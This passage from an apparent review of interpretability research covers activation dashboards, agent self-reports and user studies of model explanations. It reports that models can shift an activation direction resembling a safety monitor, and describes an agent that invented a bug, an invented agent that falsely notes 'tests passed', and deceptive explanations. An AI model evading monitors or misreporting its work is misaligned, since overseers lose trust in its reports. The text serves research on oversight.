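Jia separately measured how well the fields in an agent's written record matched its actions when every agent had to fill in the same form. Agents whose fields helped determine the action scored higher than agents whose fields were random or written afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because the scoring program used information about which fields were random or written afterwards to mark them down. Even for the full agent, the measured link between self-description and action was only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A heading such as "current state" on a display does not show that the text below it affects anything.

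### Declaring an action before taking it

Developers can also require an agent to label each action by type before taking it, and have software compare the label with the action. A coding agent's log normally lists its commands without their purpose. The labels could include gathering information, changing files, testing a hypothesis, confirming finished work and undoing an earlier change. If the agent labels a command as gathering information but the command deletes a file, the program that runs the commands can refuse it without any information about the task.

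The agent has to supply the label because the command alone often doesn't show its purpose. A programmer might run the same tests to find out whether a suspected bug exists or to confirm that a repair worked. Requiring the label and a short reason before the command runs also prevents the agent from making up a purpose after seeing the result. The stated purpose could still be a rationalisation, since a model can write a sensible reason for a command it would have chosen anyway.

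Software can check an agent's declaration only where it has consequences the software can recognise, such as when a supposedly harmless command changes a file. Even then, some commands hide their effects inside other programs. Whether the agent really doubted the hypothesis it claimed to be testing can't be verified this way. An agent would also pass the check if it correctly labelled a deletion as a change but deleted the wrong file.

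### Showing a model its own activations

Neurofeedback is a technique in which people see a measurement of their brain activity and try to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted it for models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer to get $\bar h$, measured how far this pointed along a chosen direction $w$, and turned the result into a label:

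$$y=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } w\cdot\bar h\ge\theta\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label. In an invented example with $w=(1,0)$ and $\theta=0.5$, a sentence whose average activation is (0.8, 0.3) gets label 1, and one whose average is (0.2, 0.9) gets label 0. The model saw up to 256 labeled sentences and then had to label a new one. The researchers told it that the label was a score of its brain's activation, but not which direction they had chosen.

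The models' reports became more accurate with more examples, and some directions were much easier to report than others. The easiest was one the researchers had fitted to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Among the principal components, the models reported the first few more accurately than later ones, which account for less of the variation. The models did much worse on every direction than a simple classifier that read the activations directly.

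A model can do well in this experiment without introspection. The sentence itself produces the activation that determines its label, whereas in concept injection the text doesn't reveal what the researcher injected. A reader might notice that most sentences labelled 1 describe decent behaviour, and label the next one correctly without access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that the task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They don't compare the model with another model that sees the same sentences and labels. If the second model did equally well, there would be no sign that the first had privileged access to its own state.

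### Can a model change what it is shown?

In a second task, the model had to produce activations that matched a given label. In one version, it wrote its own sentence, so it could succeed by writing about kindness or cruelty, much as a person could raise their heart rate by running. In the harder version, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model had to change its activations while processing text it hadn't chosen.

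The researchers measured control as the difference between the model's average activations when it tried to imitate label 1 and when it tried to imitate label 0, divided by their usual spread. Control was strongest for the direction related to morality, and generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. With supplied sentences, control was much weaker and close to zero in early layers, but it didn't disappear.

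Some of this control could come from the instructions alone. A model told to imitate one group of sentences can use its attention heads to carry their shared features into the text it is processing. This would shift its activations even if it never monitored them. The researchers swapped the labels in half of the trials, which rules out a reaction to the digits 0 and 1, but the model could still be reacting to the subject of the example sentences.

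To estimate how many dimensions the model can control, Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the chosen direction by the average effect on all the directions they measured. The ratio was above 1 for the components they tested from the 1st to the 32nd, and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They conclude that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so this would be a small part of its state. The estimate is rough because they tested only seven components. Control was also imprecise. For some early components, instructions aimed at other directions changed the component more than instructions aimed at it did.

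This still matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its activations. The direction fitted to moral judgements works like a simple safety monitor, and it was the direction models could shift most easily. When the largest Llama model wrote its own sentences, it sometimes pushed its activations along this direction beyond their normal range. Ji-An and colleagues therefore recommend building monitors from directions that models control less well, though these are also likely to be harder for people to interpret. The experiment used examples placed in the prompt and didn't test whether a model would try to deceive a real monitor.

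### Training what a model would say

The neurofeedback models changed their activations in response to labels in the prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers tried to make a lasting change by training a model to describe its situation differently, a method called *counterfactual reflection training*. The method is based on the idea that a model reasons partly with representations of things it might say, so changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when it isn't asked.

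The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of the model wrote a reply based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to write that reply without the principles in its prompt. They trained it only on the reply, not on the work that came before.

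Nobody asked the trained model to reflect during the tests. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one to report. The model had to take over and summarise the progress so far. The other used 100 short role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, such as by exaggerating a legal risk to increase fees. Another model scored the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

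The trained model was much more honest in both tests, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more common in its J-space, the word-linked part of its activations. The researchers then removed the directions for these words from both the original and the trained model:

| Model | Invented bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
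| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing these directions undid most of the improvement, shrinking the gap between the original and trained models from 0.18 to 0.03. In the second, the trained model's dishonesty score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original model also became more dishonest. The gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit must have come from something else.

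A simpler explanation of the first result is hard to rule out. Suppressing words related to honesty and truth makes it hard for a model to admit to inventing a bug, so removing the directions may have prevented the admission without changing the reasoning behind it. Nanda raised a similar objection to the blackmail experiment.

The training was also more similar to the first test than the name "counterfactual" suggests. Some training examples showed a model that had done something wrong, then a question and an honest reply, much as the test showed an agent that had done something wrong and then asked for a summary. The model may have learned to answer questions about its work honestly. This objection applies less to the improvement on role-plays, which were less similar to the training examples.

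The result supports part of the standard in Li's essay, which says that training a model to describe itself differently should also change its behaviour. This complicates auditing, because developers who train a model to give better accounts of itself may change the behaviour they wanted it to describe. Here the behaviour improved, but an account written before the training might no longer apply.

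### When a summary becomes part of the state

Let $m_t$ be the summary of the state $s_t$ at step $t$, with $F$ and $\pi$ again standing for the dynamics and the projection. If only a researcher sees the summary, then

$$m_t=\pi(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=F(s_t)$$

If software puts the summary into the model's context, the next state depends on it too:

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,m_t)$$

The summary is now part of the dynamics. If it is wrong, the system can start to behave as if it were right.

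Suppose a coding agent runs 40 tests and two fail. The output is long, so the agent replaces it with a note that says "tests passed". From then on it sees the note and not the output. It publishes the new version, deletes its backup and moves on to the next job. In this invented example, what the agent does next depends only on the note:

| Test results | Agent's note | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | "Tests passed" | Publish |
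| All passed | "Tests failed" | Look for a bug |
| Two failed | "Tests passed" | Publish |
| Two failed | "Tests failed" | Look for a bug |

Changing the note always changes the agent's next step, so the note passes the test of causal use. It also has predictive value, because anyone who reads it can tell what the agent will do. But in the example with the two failed tests, the note is false. A high score on Jia's measure would show that the agent's action depends on the note. To find out whether the note depends on the test results, a researcher has to change the results and see whether the agent writes a different note.

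A false note can also last a long time. If the agent has a 10% chance of rerunning the tests before each step, there is a 35% chance that it hasn't rerun them after ten steps ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). An agent that reads in its notes that the tests passed also has less reason to rerun them. If it copies the claim into a change log and a message to the user, a later reader will find three statements that seem to confirm each other but all come from the same mistake. A note that was true at first can also become false if a later edit breaks a test that had passed.

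Showing a model a summary of its own state can make the summary look more faithful than it was. Suppose an agent has no settled plan, but a tool that reads its activations reports, wrongly, that it intends to rewrite a certain file. If the report goes into the agent's context, the agent may take it as a plan and rewrite the file. The agent then does what the report predicted, but only because it read the report. To test whether the report described an existing intention, a researcher would have to keep the report out of the context and see whether the agent still rewrites the file.

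The simplest protection is to have software write the parts of a summary that it can measure. The program that runs the tests can record that 38 passed and two failed, and replace that record whenever the code changes. Software fills in the sizes and ages in VISTA's panel this way, but the agent still writes the note that stands in for an archived block. If that note is wrong, the exact text is still in the file, but the agent has no reason to look there unless it suspects a mistake. An agent can also read too much into a correct test record, since 40 passing tests can't rule out a bug that none of them checks for.

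## Do people understand a model better when shown its state?

A person who sees a display of a model's state may like it, trust the model more, predict its behaviour better, or catch more of its errors. Only the last two are signs of understanding, since people can like a chart they misread, and extra trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do, so a doctor who says she distrusts a model may still follow its advice.

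Predicting what a model will do with a new input is a more reliable sign of understanding than catching its errors, because it is harder to do without understanding the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional highlighter helped users spot wrong answers but showed nothing about how the model worked.

### A dashboard of guesses about the user

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed dashboards for chatbots in 2023. Chen, Wu and colleagues built one for the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Beside the chat, their dashboard lists the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. Users can overrule an estimate and have the model answer again.

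The guesses come from linear probes. The researchers trained them on conversations written by language models, in which the user was, for example, an older adult or a teenager. The software adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message, and the probe classifies the activation at the sentence's final token. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on role-played conversations held back from training.

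The added sentence prompts the model to make a guess that it might not have used in its reply. Chen and colleagues also trained probes without that sentence, on the activation at the end of the user's message, and used these probes' directions to change the model's guess. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and produced two replies to each question with opposite settings. GPT-4 correctly identified which reply was meant for which kind of user 93–100% of the time, so the model's replies do depend on these directions. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

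Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then used the dashboard while asking the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, 78% of the displayed guesses about age, gender and education were right. Averaged over all turns, the figure was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. These figures depend on both how well the model guesses and how well the probe reads the guess. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, so the probe had apparently read the model's mistaken guess correctly.

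Participants liked the dashboard and rated their wish to see the model's guesses at 6.11 out of 7, although five called it uncomfortable. Their trust rose when the guesses were right and often fell when they discovered stereotyping. Nearly half found biased replies. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days after he lowered his status on the dashboard. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. This is good evidence that users can catch a fault that an ordinary chat window hides, but much of their success came from the controls. They found the bias by changing a setting and comparing the replies, which is a small intervention experiment.

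### Trait scores for a chatbot

Later work applied the same approach to the chatbot's own character. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the traits that the model's activations predicted, such as empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and reported more trust in their chatbot than the other participants (5.60 against 5.13). But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

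Even the result on trust is uncertain, because trust changed by similar amounts in both groups during the study, so some of the difference between them may have existed from the start. Participants predicted the traits before they saw the chart, so the study couldn't test whether the chart improved their predictions. They did need help, since they misjudged 11 of 15 traits, mostly by expecting the model to show more of the good ones, such as honesty, than its scores indicated.

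The same researchers ran a larger study with a display that changed during the conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used Llama-3.1-8B and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. For each trait, they gave the model opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment, and collected its replies to 40 questions. They subtracted the average activation for one kind of reply from the average for the other, which gave a trait vector $v$. Whenever a user sends a message, the software takes the activation $a$ at the message's last token, before the reply begins, and computes

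$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

In an invented example with $v=(2,0)$ and $a=(1,3)$, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The 3 has no effect because it is perpendicular to the trait vector. The software then rescales each trait's score using the highest and lowest scores from simulated conversations.

To check the scores, the researchers had Claude write instructions that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. A straight line relating level to score explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for each of the six traits.

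All 246 participants first chatted without a display. In a second session, 81 again had none, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a panel tracing one trait over time. Each session included a ten-minute chat, and participants rated the six traits before and after it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and measured each person's error against the model's average scores during the chat:

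$$\text{error}=\sqrt{\tfrac16\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t-\text{score}_t)^2}$$

In the first session, typical errors were 0.6–0.7, and ratings were less accurate after the chat than before it. In the second session, errors were 0.36 standard deviations lower for people with either display than for people without one. Errors were also lower with the updating display than with the fixed one, by 0.32, but this difference was not significant when the researchers compared ratings with the final scores instead of the average. The displays helped mostly with a chatbot told to be bold and to play any role, which was harder to judge than an ordinary assistant.

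People without a display also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot and trusted it more, while people with one did not. The group's first study, however, had linked a display to more trust. A change in trust in either direction is therefore weak evidence of whether a display works.

### Did people learn about the model or the chart?

The second study measured error against the same scores that the displays showed, so people could do better by copying the chart. The displays had their largest effect (0.49 standard deviations) on the ratings before the chat, when the chart was next to the rating form. Karny and colleagues reply that the ratings after the chat required people to judge the whole conversation, which no single chart showed. But someone who has watched a chart for ten minutes can estimate its average without learning anything else about the model.

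One participant with the updating display ignored it, saying they could tell from the replies whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. They called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score from the model's activations was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a large error. But the replies read as supportive, and no independent readers judged the conversation. The activations may have reflected a coldness that didn't show in the text, or the score may have been wrong.

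There is some evidence for each. A participant who saw the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The live score, which this participant couldn't see, had dropped to −0.65. But it dropped when the conversation turned to retirement accounts, and another participant's questions about politics and savings also coincided with low empathy scores. The score may partly track whether the subject calls for sympathy. If so, a low value wouldn't mean the model had become uncaring.

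A stricter study would ask people to predict the chatbot's next reply, or to identify replies that sacrifice accuracy to flatter them, and then check their answers against the actual replies.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Experiments on written explanations do have an outside standard, because the researchers know which answers are right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises some earlier findings. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people adjust their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for language models, although sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers.

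Palod and colleagues' own experiment used hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
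|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers, so it improved people's judgements as much as the two-sided arguments did. The results for one-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, because those explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers.

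The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. People accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, so the safer conclusion is that none of the explanations helped much.

In 83.0% of cases, people said the explanation written afterwards helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that explanation to support an answer DeepSeek-R1 had already given. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

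People can trust a model less and still rely on its text. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches claims in a model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. People trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but several still edited the model's text very little. Learning the interface may have taken time they needed for editing.

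### Can readers predict the model's next answer?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which may be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the new question. Others misled people with a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

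Language models gained far more than people did from the same kinds of explanation. When Hong and Roth used models as readers, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people had also answered, each with two possible answers, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so models are a poor substitute for human readers here.

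This limits what we can conclude about people from the most favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer, and another model then predicts its answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8–10.8 percentage points. Because there is less room to improve when prediction is already easy, the researchers also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

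$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is consistent with privileged access, although a model's similarity to itself could again explain some of the advantage.

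Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used open-ended prompts on which models had behaved oddly or made mistakes. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A short patient profile has only a few features, so naming the decisive one helps a lot, whereas almost anything in an open-ended prompt might matter. *Counterfactual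 Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. A doctor may therefore get the least help from explanations that discuss treatment at length.

### How the design changes what people see

A display's labels can imply more than its probe measures. Both trait displays use "honest" as the opposite of "sycophantic". A low sycophancy score means the activation points away from flattery, but a user will probably read "honest" as a promise that the chatbot's statements are true, even though a blunt chatbot can still be wrong or lie. Similarly, the 2024 dashboard presents its percentages as the chatbot's own confidence, but they come from a probe trained on role-played users.

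An unreliable score also looks the same as a reliable one. The 2025 study checked its scores using instructions at five levels. Someone who always guessed the middle level would typically be off by 1.41 levels. The best trait score explained 90% of the variation, which cuts the typical error to $1.41\sqrt{1-0.90}\approx0.45$. The hallucination score explained only 34%, which leaves the error at 1.15, hardly better than having no score. The chart drew both the same way, with "truthful" as the opposite of "hallucinatory". Drawing the weaker score as a wide, faded bar or leaving it out would have warned users.

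Alerts can also exaggerate changes. After each message, the updating display announced a "Behavioral Swing" in whichever trait had changed most, so users got an alert even when nothing important had happened. A real change in sycophancy, however, might barely change the sycophancy score. In simulated chats with the ordinary assistant, messages written to provoke sycophancy moved that score by only 0.06 on average, while messages written to provoke empathy moved the empathy score by 0.66.

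The chart shows only the traits its designers chose. It displays six combinations of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, so the activation can change in at least 4,090 independent directions without moving any bar. If the chatbot began to encourage a user's delusions in a way that none of the six vectors detected, the chart would show no warning, and a user who had learned to rely on it might be slower to notice than someone who only read the replies. An "other changes" indicator could show that the activation had moved far from its usual range, but not what the movement meant.

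### Explaining in conversation

In a conversation, a user can ask about more than six traits chosen in advance. Some interpretability researchers therefore want a model to teach users about itself over several turns. The model would infer what the user believes about it, correct mistakes, and choose examples the user can follow. A doctor could ask which symptom mattered most, object that the patient's age seems more important, and learn where the model's assessment differs. The researchers also hope that people who understand AI systems will keep making decisions themselves instead of handing them over to the systems.

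They also suggest combining conversation with experiments. Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and talk to them while testing what a region does. Similarly, researchers could disable part of a model, ask it to describe what has changed, and check its description against what they disabled, which the model doesn't control.

Without such a check, a model that can infer what its user believes can also predict what the user will find convincing. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that this ability could make models better at deception, and they don't offer the proposal mainly as a way to catch deceptive models. An explainer can also mislead people unintentionally. In Hong and Roth's study, a single fixed explanation raised participants' confidence far more than their accuracy, and one tailored to each reader could widen that gap. Danry and colleagues reported in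 2025 that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

None of these experiments tested whether a long conversation with a model helps people predict it. In a fair test, one group would question the model about its behaviour while another spent the same time trying it on inputs they chose themselves. Both groups would then predict its answers to new questions and say how sure they were. If the first group were more confident but no more accurate, the conversation would have made them feel they understood the model better without helping them predict it.
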